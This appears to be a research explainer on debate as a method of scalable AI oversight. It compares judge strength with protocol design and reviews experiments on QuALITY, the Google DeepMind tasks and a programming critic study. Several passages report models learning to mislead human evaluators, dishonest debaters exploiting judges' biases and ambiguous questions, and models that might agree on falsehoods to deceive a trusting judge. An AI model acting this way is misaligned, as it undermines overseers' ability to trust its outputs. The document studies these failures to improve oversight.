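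Yudkowsky's claim is broader than the judge-first view because it concerns the organisations that would choose the judges, write the rules and decide when to trust the results. If he is right, neither a better debate format nor a somewhat better judge would be enough. The study by Wen and colleagues gives a small example of how such organisations might go wrong. If a company checks its model with the kind of people the model has learned to mislead, the model's approval ratings will go up and the company may conclude that the model has improved.

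Irving disagrees even though he isn't confident in current methods. "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale," he says in the 80,000 Hours interview. He says there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, although he helped design prover-estimator debate. But he sees this as a problem that research can work on. His new organisation, Resolution, aims to find such obstacles in theory and in small experiments, show which algorithms fail and which get past them, and pass the results to the companies. On this view, the limits of human judges are a reason to look for better protocols.

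### Who judges the judge?

People can judge better with more time, training and tools. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were weak partly because they had only three minutes, and most people need much longer to read a whole QuALITY text. But Wen and colleagues note that establishing the truth usually takes several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training. When a model's work is beyond every expert, more time may not help, and a stronger judge has to be an AI system.

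Someone then has to make sure the AI judge is trustworthy. If it learns from human verdicts, it can pick up human mistakes. The reward models in the QuALITY experiments were AI judges of this kind, and training against them produced answers that misled people. If the judge is as capable as the model it oversees, its developers face the original problem again, because they need a way to tell whether the judge's verdicts are right.

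In a thought experiment, Irving imagines that developers could send a perfect superintelligent model back in time to supervise its own training. He thinks that would work, possibly with exactly the algorithms that companies use today. This is close to the purest form of the judge-first view, which holds that with a good enough supervisor, the methods hardly need to change. But that supervisor doesn't exist until the training is over, so developers have to use slightly weaker models to guide stronger ones, and Irving says "we just don't know" whether that works.

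Much depends on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. Irving recalls arguing about this around 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. He says Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it was scaled up. Irving expects a sudden shift somewhere between human-level and superhuman ability, and all of today's data comes from models that have not reached that point. As an example, he cites Sparrow, a model his team at Google DeepMind trained to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they then trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems.

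Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better than Sparrow did, but he thinks it unwise to count on this as much as companies do. An AI judge would need to generalise in a similar way, because its developers can train and test it only on questions whose answers someone can check, but would then have to rely on it for questions no one can check.

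## The case that each depends on the other

A third view holds that the gain from improving either the protocol or the judge depends on the other. It draws on a condition in each of the previous arguments. The theory of debate needs a judge who gets the last small question right, and a judge who could recognise the decisive point still needs someone to raise it. If this view is right, which improvement raises accuracy more depends on the starting protocol and judge.

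In the invented formula from the previous section, ½ + ½pr, the gain from a better protocol depends on the strength of the judge. Raising p, the chance that the protocol brings out the decisive point, from 0.5 to 1 adds 7.5 percentage points for the weak judge (r = 0.3) and 20 points for the strong one (r = 0.8).

### The interaction

Compare an old protocol with a new one and a weak judge with a strong one. With A(P, J) for accuracy as before, the interaction is

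[A(new P, strong J) − A(old P, strong J)] − [A(new P, weak J) − A(old P, weak J)]

The interaction between protocol and judge strength is the protocol gain for the strong judge minus the protocol gain for the weak judge. If it is positive, better protocols and stronger judges are complements, because a stronger judge increases the gain from the new protocol. If it is negative, they are substitutes. If it is zero, the two gains add together.

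The new protocol might be a long technical debate that a weak judge can hardly follow, or it might be a critic who points to the faulty line in a program, which a strong judge would usually have found anyway. With invented accuracies, the two cases might look like this.

| Case | Judge | Old protocol | New protocol | Protocol gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical debate (complements) | Weak | 55% | 58% | 3 points | |
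| | Strong | 65% | 80% | 15 points | 15 − 3 = +12 |
| Faulty line (substitutes) | Weak | 55% | 75% | 20 points | |
| | Strong | 80% | 85% | 5 points | 5 − 20 = −15 |

Comparing judge gains gives the same interaction. In the technical debate, the stronger judge adds 10 points under the old protocol and 22 under the new one, and the difference is again 12. So if the gain from a better protocol depends on the judge, the gain from a stronger judge must also depend on the protocol.

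The order of the changes also affects which one appears to matter more. In the technical debate, a team that changes the protocol first gains 3 points from the protocol and then 22 from the judge, while a team that changes the judge first gains 10 points from the judge and then 15 from the protocol. Both teams go from 55% to 80%, but the first would credit mostly the judge and the second mostly the protocol. In the faulty-line case, whichever change comes first appears larger (20 points and then 10, or 25 and then 5).

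Whether better protocols and stronger judges are substitutes or complements can also depend on the scale used to measure accuracy. Suppose a protocol raises a weak judge's accuracy from 60% to 75% and a strong judge's from 85% to 94%. Measured in percentage points, the gains are 15 and 9, so protocol quality and judge strength are substitutes. But the protocol removes 38% of the weak judge's errors and 60% of the strong judge's, so on that scale they are complements. A claim that they are substitutes is therefore more convincing if it also holds for the share of errors removed or for log-odds.

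### A judge too weak to use the help

One proposal is that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, and can make weaker judges less accurate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for experiments on people as judges, describes debate as an amplifier. In its account, a strong judge who follows the arguments reaches better answers than they could alone. If the judge is weak, the debaters learn to exploit the judge's biases, which makes the answers worse.

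The paper's examples suggest that the threshold depends less on what judges know at the start than on how they respond to evidence. Two judges who hold the same false belief would score the same unaided. Debate would help the one who drops the belief when a debater shows why it is wrong, and hurt the one who accepts any source that supports it. Carro and colleagues prompted models with a true or a false belief before having them judge debates. They saw something like amplification in Claude Sonnet 4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth from either starting point.

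Majority voting is a simple case in which amplification has an exact threshold, which is 50% accuracy per judge. If seven independent judges are each right 60% of the time on a two-option question, their majority is right 71% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time. Debate has no comparable theorem for real judges, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* calls the threshold model "only intuition". It warns that the region between failure and success could be very large, and that the threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. In that case, average accuracy over a set of questions would rise gradually with judge strength, even if each question had a sharp threshold.

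If a protocol helps only judges above some threshold of ability, better protocols and stronger judges depend on each other when the weak judge is below the threshold and the strong judge is above it. If both judges are above it, a better protocol could raise their accuracy by about the same amount, which is roughly what "AI safety via debate" (2018) expected.

### A judge too strong to need the help

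The gain from a better protocol can also shrink as the judge improves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model against an AI judge. They reasoned that a judge who can't solve a problem has to rely on what the debaters write and so should gain more from an extra round. A rebuttal round helped a judge they had deliberately weakened but made no difference for their standard judge.

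*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* gives a mathematical reason why some protocols might behave like this. In its cooperative format, two models that begin with different answers look for the point that causes their disagreement, and either may change its mind. The paper shows that accuracy is approximately T + Dq, where T is the share of questions on which the models end up agreeing on the right answer, D is the share on which they still disagree, and q is the judge's chance of picking the right side on those questions. In an ordinary debate neither model may switch sides, so D is 1, T is 0 and accuracy is q.

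Suppose the cooperative models agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on the wrong one 30% of the time and still disagree 10% of the time. A weak judge who can only guess (q = 0.5) scores 50% with debate and 65% with the cooperative format, a gain of 15 points. A strong judge (q = 0.9) scores 90% with debate and 69% with the cooperative format, a loss of 21 points. The interaction is therefore −21 − 15 = −36 points. The cooperative format settles most disputes before they reach the judge, which helps the weak judge and harms the strong one.

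This protection against a weak judge has a drawback. When GPT-4o-mini judged these discussions, it accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, and accuracy was high partly because it so rarely overruled them. The paper assumes that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. If they had agreed on a falsehood in order to mislead, a judge like this would almost never have noticed.

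The paper also proves that exchanges of this kind can be guaranteed to benefit the judge only if the judge is less capable than the better of the two models. Here, a guarantee means that no exchange could harm the judge's accuracy and at least one would improve it. A weaker judge won't necessarily gain, and a judge as capable as the models may still gain from a critic that notices something it overlooked.

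### Able to check the help and still in need of it

A protocol helps a judge only if the judge can check the help and still needs it. In the dispute over 91, a judge who can't multiply can't tell whether Bob is right that 7 × 13 = 91, and a judge who already knows that 91 isn't prime learns nothing from him. Bob's argument leads to a better verdict only if the judge can multiply but hadn't thought of 7 and 13.

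How much a protocol raises accuracy depends on the judge's ability. A weak judge gains little because it can't use the help. Above some threshold, the gain grows as the judge becomes able to check more, then shrinks as the judge starts to find the answers alone.

Suppose a judge can answer a share s of two-option questions alone and guesses on the rest. Let c be the share of the remaining questions on which it recognises the decisive point when a protocol presents it. If the protocol always presents that point and never misleads the judge, it raises accuracy by ½(1 − s)c over the unaided judge.

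| Judge | Answers alone (s) | Can check the rest (c) | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with protocol | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Middling | 0.4 | 0.8 | 70% | 94% | 24 points |
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.9 | 90% | 99% | 9 points |

Better protocols and stronger judges are complements between the weak and the middling judge (an interaction of +19) and substitutes between the middling and the strong one (−15). An experiment that used only the weak and the strong judge would find an interaction of +4, which might suggest that protocol and judge strength hardly affect each other. At least three judges are needed to detect that the benefit of a better protocol rises and then falls as judges get stronger.

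The formula also shows that the kind of strength matters. Teaching a judge more about the subject tends to raise s, which makes the protocol less useful, whereas training it to evaluate arguments raises c, which makes the protocol more useful. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* similarly separates skill at judging from knowledge, and suggests that this skill might carry over to new subjects where expertise does not. Since s and c will often rise together, a general improvement in the judge could raise or lower the gain from the protocol.

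In a hidden-text task, s stays close to zero however capable the judge is. A stronger judge weighs the quotations better but needs them just as much, so the gain from a better protocol should rise with judge strength, making the two complements. In a visible-text task, the gain can rise and then fall as judges get stronger. Two experiments could therefore find interactions of opposite sign without contradicting each other.

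Harder questions move a given judge to the left on the curve. Someone who easily checks a model's school mathematics today may be a middling judge of its university mathematics and a weak judge of its research. As the questions got harder, the protocol would become more useful to that person and then less useful, unless it also made the decisive points easier to check. People may therefore not be able to keep the same role as models improve. Narrowing a dispute to smaller claims is an attempt to solve this problem by raising c.

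Versions of the two conditions appear in several papers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists them as requirements for a useful experiment. The debaters must know more than the judge, since otherwise one could just ask the judge, and the judge must have some facts to check. It gives the example of a coin flip that only the debaters have seen, which leaves the judge nothing to check. Kenton and colleagues (2024) looked for benefits from debate when the judge was weaker than the debaters "but not too weak". They thought that Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the debates, and that using Gemini 1.5 Pro as both judge and debater left no gap between the two for debate to close. Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic must classify answers better than the judge does and that the judge must check what the critic says, though they call this a hypothesis because it rests on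 five pairings of models.

### What each view predicts

An experiment could test all three views by having several judges, from weak to strong, decide the same questions unaided and under two or more protocols, with the same debaters throughout. Repeating it with stronger debaters would test the views further.

| What the experiment measures | If the protocol matters most | If the judge matters most | If each depends on the other |
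|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gain for different judges | Large for every judge above a modest threshold | Small for weak judges | Largest for middling judges, small or negative at both ends |
| Judge gain under different protocols | Small once the judge is above the threshold | Large under every protocol | Large where the protocol leaves the judge much to check, small where it leaves little |
| Interaction | Near zero above the threshold | Zero or positive | Positive among weaker judges, negative among stronger ones |
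| Larger lever | The protocol from most starting points | The judge from most starting points | Changes with the starting point |
| Stronger debaters, same judge | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy stalls or falls | Accuracy rises until the judge can no longer check the arguments |

The third column of predictions applies to visible tasks. With hidden text, the third view predicts a positive interaction throughout, which is also consistent with the judge-first view, so a hidden-text experiment would do little to distinguish the two. The views differ most in the row on the larger lever.

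Testing judges under a single protocol isn't enough to tell the judge-first view from the third view. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that in debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, the judge's performance rose with its general capability while the debaters' performance stayed level. This fits the judge-first view, but it also fits the third view if the judges were on the left of the hump. Deciding between them would require knowing how the same judges did without the debate.

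An interaction is also hard to measure precisely, because it combines four accuracies, each with its own sampling error. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions for each task in 2024. With that many questions in each of the four combinations, accuracies around 70% and independent verdicts, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about plus or minus 16 points, which is larger than either interaction in the first table above. Using the same questions for all four combinations usually narrows the margin, and so does pooling several tasks. But pooling can hide a hump if the same judge is weak on one task and strong on another.

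The third view's weakness is that it can explain almost any result if researchers decide afterwards which judges were too weak and which were too strong. To test it fairly, they would have to place the judges on the curve beforehand. They could measure how often each judge answers correctly alone, and how often it can tell a sound objection from an unsound one when it sees only the objection. It would be evidence against the view if judges who failed the objection test still gained a lot from debate, or if judges who passed it but often answered wrongly alone gained nothing.

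## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source text

The largest accuracy gains from protocols in this field come from experiments on QuALITY's reading questions in which the judge could not see the story. The first two debate experiments on these questions found no gain, but their judges could look at the story for a short time.

### Two experiments without a gain

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Each writer read a whole story and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, adding one to three passages from the story as evidence. The arguments for the two answers were independent of each other, so the judge saw no rebuttals. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked the answer they had defended.

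The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They all had 90 seconds with the full story. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had the writers' passages, and in a third they had the passages and the arguments. Clicking on a passage took them to its place in the story. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments did not clearly improve their accuracy. In a later survey, judges who said they had read the passages were significantly more accurate than those who hadn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of respondents said they mistrusted the arguments.

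One possible reason was that neither side had rebutted the other's arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore paid writers to rebut the existing arguments, again with passages from the story. The researchers kept the 16 of 32 judges who did best in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each verdict, with the option to abstain.

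With the arguments and rebuttals, judges were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% and abstained on the rest. With only the story and the passages, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Excluding abstentions, accuracy was 78% with the arguments and 81% without them. The researchers then changed the rewards so that abstaining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure, and accuracy was 83% in both conditions. None of these differences was statistically significant.

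These judges were already about 80% accurate before they heard any arguments. Readers without a time limit get about 90% on QuALITY's hard questions, so the arguments could raise the judges' accuracy by perhaps ten points at most.

### Debate students and GPT-4

Some of the same researchers at New York University then removed the judge's access to the story. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from the university's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. They took questions from the hard subset and dropped any that a reader could answer from one or two sentences of the story.

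A debater could write 750 characters in each round, of which 250 could be verified quotes. A lone consultant got twice as much space, so the judge saw about the same amount of text per round under both protocols. Between rounds the judge asked questions, stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of their final probability on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who put 50% on the right answer and stopped at once would score −1, while one who put 90% on it after two extra rounds would score about −0.25.

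Michael and colleagues used human judges, with either humans or GPT-4 as debaters. They didn't test an unaided judge, but in 91% of debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%, which is close to guessing.

| Debaters | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
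| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |

With human debaters, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). Human debate was also the only one of the four conditions in which judges scored better than they would have by answering 50% at the start. In the other three, they were right at least 74% of the time but lost more points for extra rounds and confident wrong answers than they had gained.

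Debate did not raise accuracy with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was also a poor debater, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for people.

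Michael and colleagues conclude that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. This conclusion rests on comparing one group of people with one model. Debates between people began in February 2023, but the consultancies and the GPT-4 sessions didn't begin until that summer. The judges had more practice by then, which should, if anything, have favoured consultancy. The GPT-4 sessions showed no clear advantage for debate, but there were so few of them that the 95% margin on the difference between debate and consultancy is about 12 points either way. That doesn't rule out a gain as large as the one with human debaters.

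### Debate between models that try to persuade

Khan and colleagues found a clear gain in accuracy with models as both debaters and judges. They hid the story from the judge and ran three rounds with verified quotes. In their main results, the debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model. Each argument was limited to 150 words for a debater and 300 for a consultant, so the judge read at most 900 words over three rounds in either protocol. The limits were necessary because model judges preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse.

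A method called best-of-16 made the debaters more persuasive. In each round, a debater wrote 16 versions of its argument. Another GPT-4-Turbo, which hadn't read the story, saw each version next to a dummy reply in which the opponent just insisted on being right, and gave the probability that it would side with the debater. The version with the highest probability went into the debate. In one example, the debater had to argue that a narrator did not admire a man called Gorb. A version that quoted the narrator's curt goodbye got 99.98%, while one that included his remark that he could appreciate Gorb's cleverness got 95%. The selection doesn't depend on which answer is true, so it also helps the debater with the wrong answer.

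To find out how persuasion affects accuracy, the researchers entered 20 debaters in a tournament, using four models with different amounts of this selection. Each debater argued both sides of 291 questions before a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The researchers calculated each debater's Elo rating, as used in chess, from the share of debates it won. Averaged over three judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60. With a gap of 201 points, the stronger debater should win about 76% of debates between the two.

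The more persuasive the debaters were, the more accurate the judge became. Greater persuasiveness helped debaters defend wrong answers, but it helped them more with right ones. In consultancy, however, accuracy fell as the consultant became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest this happened because RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones. Human judges were also less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo.

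This result is the best experimental support for the hope in "AI safety via debate" that stronger debaters would help a fixed judge more. But the strongest debater was a 2023 model that picked the best of a few prepared arguments and had not been trained to win. Khan and colleagues also had to keep adjusting their prompts because debaters arguing for the wrong answer often conceded.

### What the accuracy figures measure

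The main accuracy figures for a model judge are 48% unaided, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. For human judges, they are 60%, 78% and 88%, respectively. These figures come from several sets of questions.

The model judge was almost certainly GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues don't name it next to these figures, but they report the debate result as one for "stronger judges", and GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest they tried. They ran model judges on the 47 questions that people judged and on a separate set of 400, but they don't say which set the figures describe. They give the debate figure more exactly as 75.6%, and compare it with 92.5% for a model judge that had read the story. Each debate got two verdicts, with the order of the answers swapped, so the smaller set would give 94 verdicts and the larger set 800. Those two figures probably come from the larger set, because they match 605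 and 740 right verdicts out of 800, and no whole number out of 94 rounds to either.

The human accuracies of 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate come from 953 verdicts by 21 judges on the same 47 questions. They pool sessions in which the judge only read the transcript with sessions in which the judge could also ask questions. Debate was equally accurate in both formats, and its advantage over consultancy was significant in both (p = 0.001 when judges only read, p = 0.048 when they could ask questions). The 60% for unaided people comes from a later batch of 24 different questions, so the 28-point gain over unaided judges, unlike the 10-point gain over consultancy, doesn't compare verdicts on the same questions.

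Khan and colleagues show error bars only in charts, so the margins below are rough calculations from the numbers of questions and verdicts. For the model judge, the smaller margin assumes 400 questions and the larger assumes 47. For human judges, the smaller margin treats every verdict as independent, and the larger counts each question only once because several people judged each question.

| Judge | Help | Accuracy | 95% margin |
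|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | None | 48% | ±5 to ±14 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Consultancy | 54% | ±5 to ±14 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Debate | 76% | ±4 to ±12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | The whole story | 92.5% | ±3 to ±8 |
| People | None | 60% | ±4 to ±20 |
| People | Consultancy | 78% | ±4 to ±12 |
| People | Debate | 88% | ±3 to ±9 |

The 28-point gain over no help is larger than chance would explain for both kinds of judge, even with the widest margins of error. The 10-point gain over consultancy for people is less certain on these 47 questions, but earlier experiments support it. Before the main test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with people, each on new questions. Debate did better than consultancy every time they compared the two, and the accuracy of judges who only read the debate transcript stayed between 86% and 92% across all the experiments.

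Khan and colleagues never gave human judges the story. They used the 89% accuracy of QuALITY's own readers on the hard subset as their ceiling, but expected the true ceiling to be higher because they had kept only questions that all of those readers answered correctly.

A consultant raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 78%, even though it defended the wrong answer half the time, but raised GPT-4-Turbo's only from 48% to 54%. Most of the model's gain came from adding an opponent. This fits another observation by Khan and colleagues, that model judges tend to believe what they are told and sometimes trusted quotes that the software had marked as unverified.

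### Why the later experiments found gains

The simplest explanation is that the later judges had more room to improve. Without any arguments, judges in the two-turn experiment were right about 80% of the time, while the accuracy of judges in the later experiments was at or near 50%.

The experiments also differed in what they compared debate with. In the 2022 experiments, judges who saw no arguments still saw the passages that writers for both answers had picked. The experiments therefore tested what arguments add to that evidence, and found that they added nothing. The later experiments compared debate with a consultant who picks evidence for one side only. It may well be that evidence from two sides is much better than evidence from one, and that arguments add little once the judge has evidence from both.

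Michael and colleagues offer two further explanations. Their debaters had to expect another round, which made lying riskier, and their judges could ask questions. Both are plausible, but in Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges did no better with more rounds than with one or two, and human judges were no more accurate when they could ask questions.

It is harder to say why Michael and colleagues found no gain with GPT-4 when Khan and colleagues did. Best-of-16 selection doesn't fully explain the difference, because debate still beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first trial with people, which used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues and no selection of arguments. The two studies also used different prompts and pools of judges, and Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, any of which might have mattered. Chance could also account for part of the difference,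 because Michael and colleagues ran few GPT-4 debates.

### Does debate only supply missing facts?

A sceptic could accept all these gains but argue that debate only gave the judge facts from the story and did not help with any difficult reasoning.

Much of the evidence suggests that quotes from the source text help judges more than arguments do. In the one-turn experiment, passages helped and arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. Of the human judges who answered their survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes, whereas only 14% involved an answer that needed large inferences beyond the text.

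The gain also disappeared when Khan and colleagues let the judge see everything the debaters saw. GPT-4 debated multiple-choice questions before a GPT-4 judge, and on nine of ten sets of questions the judge did worse than a single model answering without a debate. When GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2, the judge's accuracy didn't improve. Khan and colleagues attributed this to the weak judge's inability to weigh arguments, and they recommended hiding text from the judge partly because it forces the judge to use the debate.

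However, the amount of the story revealed to the judge doesn't fully explain accuracy. In the experiment of Michael and colleagues, judges were 10 points less accurate with consultancy than with debate, although human consultants revealed more of the story on average (5.8%) than the two debaters did together (3.5%). Judges in consultancy lacked the evidence that a consultant arguing for the wrong answer had a reason to leave out. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from such a consultant.

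One way to separate the two effects is to give the judge evidence from both sides without letting the sides reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) does this with double consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultancy for each answer.

| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
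| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with a single consultancy, and nearly all of that gain came from hearing both sides. On the harder ones, letting the debaters answer each other accounted for 3.7 of the 9 points. Only this small part of the gain could have come from refutation.

The sceptic is therefore mostly right about the 28-point gain over an unaided judge, since a judge with no access to the story would gain from almost any source that was right more often than not. The sceptic is less right about the gain over consultancy, which comes from getting balanced evidence out of models that have a reason to hide some of it. The same problem arises in real oversight, when someone relies on an AI system to search a million lines of code or ten thousand documents and can check a quoted line but can't read everything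 to see what the system left out. Neither gain shows that debate would help with a proof or a scientific argument in which every fact is already on the page and the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak models differed only in access to information. Michael and colleagues describe the expertise gap in their experiment as a limited kind. They also note that some expert knowledge, such as a pattern one recognises only after seeing thousands of cases, may not fit in a few quotes.

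### Has anyone repeated this with newer models?

It is hard to find a full repeat with models from 2025 or 2026 in which people judge unaided, with consultancy and with debate. Some researchers still hide the source text from the judge. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), debaters read a QuALITY story and argue before a model judge that sees only the transcript. However, the paper is about evolving better debating strategies, not about how much debate helps people. Carro and colleagues tested people in 2026 but chose to give their debaters no information that the judges lacked.

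With newer models, the old results could change in either direction. A newer debater would probably choose better quotes, and poor quotes were the main cause of wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates. It would probably also defend wrong answers better than GPT-4 did in 2023, when judges caught it 87% of the time. The stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warned that GPT-4 had probably seen them in training, so a model acting as judge might answer from memory. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without help, which suggests that it couldn't. A newer judge would have to take the same test first, because if it scored well above 50%, the story would no longer be hidden from it.

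## Experiments in which the judge sees the whole problem

In the largest 2024 study of tasks where the judge sees the whole problem, debate rarely made judges more accurate than judging alone. A 2026 study found clear gains in accuracy on programming problems and puzzles, but only for some pairs of models. In that study, the critic was free to agree with the answer under review.

### Nine tasks from Google DeepMind

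Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets and converted them all to a two-option format. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated and consulted in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all now far behind current models.

| Task type | Question sets |
|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation that only the debaters see |
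| Visible text | MMLU (school and college exam questions); TruthfulQA; GSM8K (school mathematics, with short programs as answers); PrOntoQA (logic exercises); GPQA (very hard science questions) |
| Visible text and images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) |

GPQA appears twice so that the same kind of question can be compared with and without hidden text.

Each debate had three rounds. In every round, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four versions of each argument and picked the one it rated most persuasive. The consultant defended the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another.

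| Task type | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the unaided judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Debate better | Debate better, except with the weakest judge |
| Visible text | Debate better | Small gain or none |
| Visible text and images | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

On the visible-text tasks, only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, was significantly more accurate with debate than alone (p = 0.037). If debate never helped, at least one of four independent tests would still give a p-value that low about one time in seven. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate has little or no advantage over the unaided judge when nothing is hidden. On the hidden-text tasks, every judge, even a weak one, did best when it read the article itself.

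To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 24 debates on visible tasks that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged incorrectly. Half were from PrOntoQA, where a question might state that Fae is a cat and ask whether Fae is herbivorous. The right option is a chain of reasoning, and the wrong option is the same chain with its statements reversed. In 11 of these 12 debates the judge made a mistake in logic, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. In those cases the debate had already shown the judge the decisive point.

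The other 12 debates were from TruthfulQA. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. Barnes and Christiano had seen human debaters use the same tactic. Two more errors occurred because the judge let the dishonest debater draw its attention to one part of the question.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Debate's lead over consultancy means less than it seems to, because the consultant in these experiments defends the wrong answer half the time. Let t be the chance that the judge sides with a consultant who is defending the right answer, and f the chance that it sides with one who is defending the wrong answer. The judge's accuracy is then

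½t + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(t − f)

Suppose a judge working alone is right 80% of the time, but sides with a consultant 95% of the time when the consultant is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the consultant is right half the time, the judge's accuracy in consultancy is 67.5%. Now suppose the two sides' arguments in a debate cancel out, and the judge keeps its original opinion. Its accuracy would be 12.5 points higher in debate than in consultancy, even though it learned nothing from the debate.

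Consultancy sometimes makes judges less accurate than they are alone. On the image questions of Kenton and colleagues, the judge was significantly less accurate with consultancy than without help. When Carro and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 judge consultancies by the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). Experiments that compare a protocol with assigned consultancy therefore also need to compare it with the unaided judge.

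Despite this weakness, Kenton and colleagues used assigned consultancy to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

The alternative, open consultancy, has the opposite bias. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer on 84% of the visible-text questions. With this consultant, the trusting judge in the example would be right 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.40 = 86% of the time, although it would be no better at spotting errors than before. *Confirmation bias* (2025) still uses open consultancy as its baseline, comparing participants who get it alone with participants who also get further help.

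### A critic who may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues compared proposer-and-critic debate with open consultancy using macro-F1, which doesn't reward a judge for approving everything. In both protocols, a model writes a solution and then defends it in two rounds of speeches. In debate, a second copy of the model also speaks in each round as the critic. Both protocols start from the same stored solution, so any difference in scores comes from what the judge reads after it.

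The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A program is right if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle answer is right if every cell of the grid matches. They looked for the hardest problems that software could grade, because models had already mastered many of the older problem sets.

If a is the number of right answers the judge approves, b the number of wrong answers it rejects and e the number of mistakes of either kind, the two F1 scores that macro-F1 averages are

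F1 for "correct" = 2a / (2a + e)

F1 for "incorrect" = 2b / (2b + e)

When most answers are right and a judge improves mainly at catching wrong ones, macro-F1 rises more than accuracy. For example, a hypothetical judge might see 74 right answers and 26 wrong ones, approve 70 of the right ones and reject only 8 of the wrong ones, making 22 mistakes. Its accuracy is 78%, and its F1 scores are 0.86 for right answers and 0.42 for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.64. If a critic helps it reject 16 of the wrong answers, its mistakes fall to 14. Accuracy then rises by 8 points, to 86%, while macro-F1 rises by 16 points, to 0.80.

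The table gives the results for all five pairings. The B in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, and the solving rates are for each model working alone.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain over open consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
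| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
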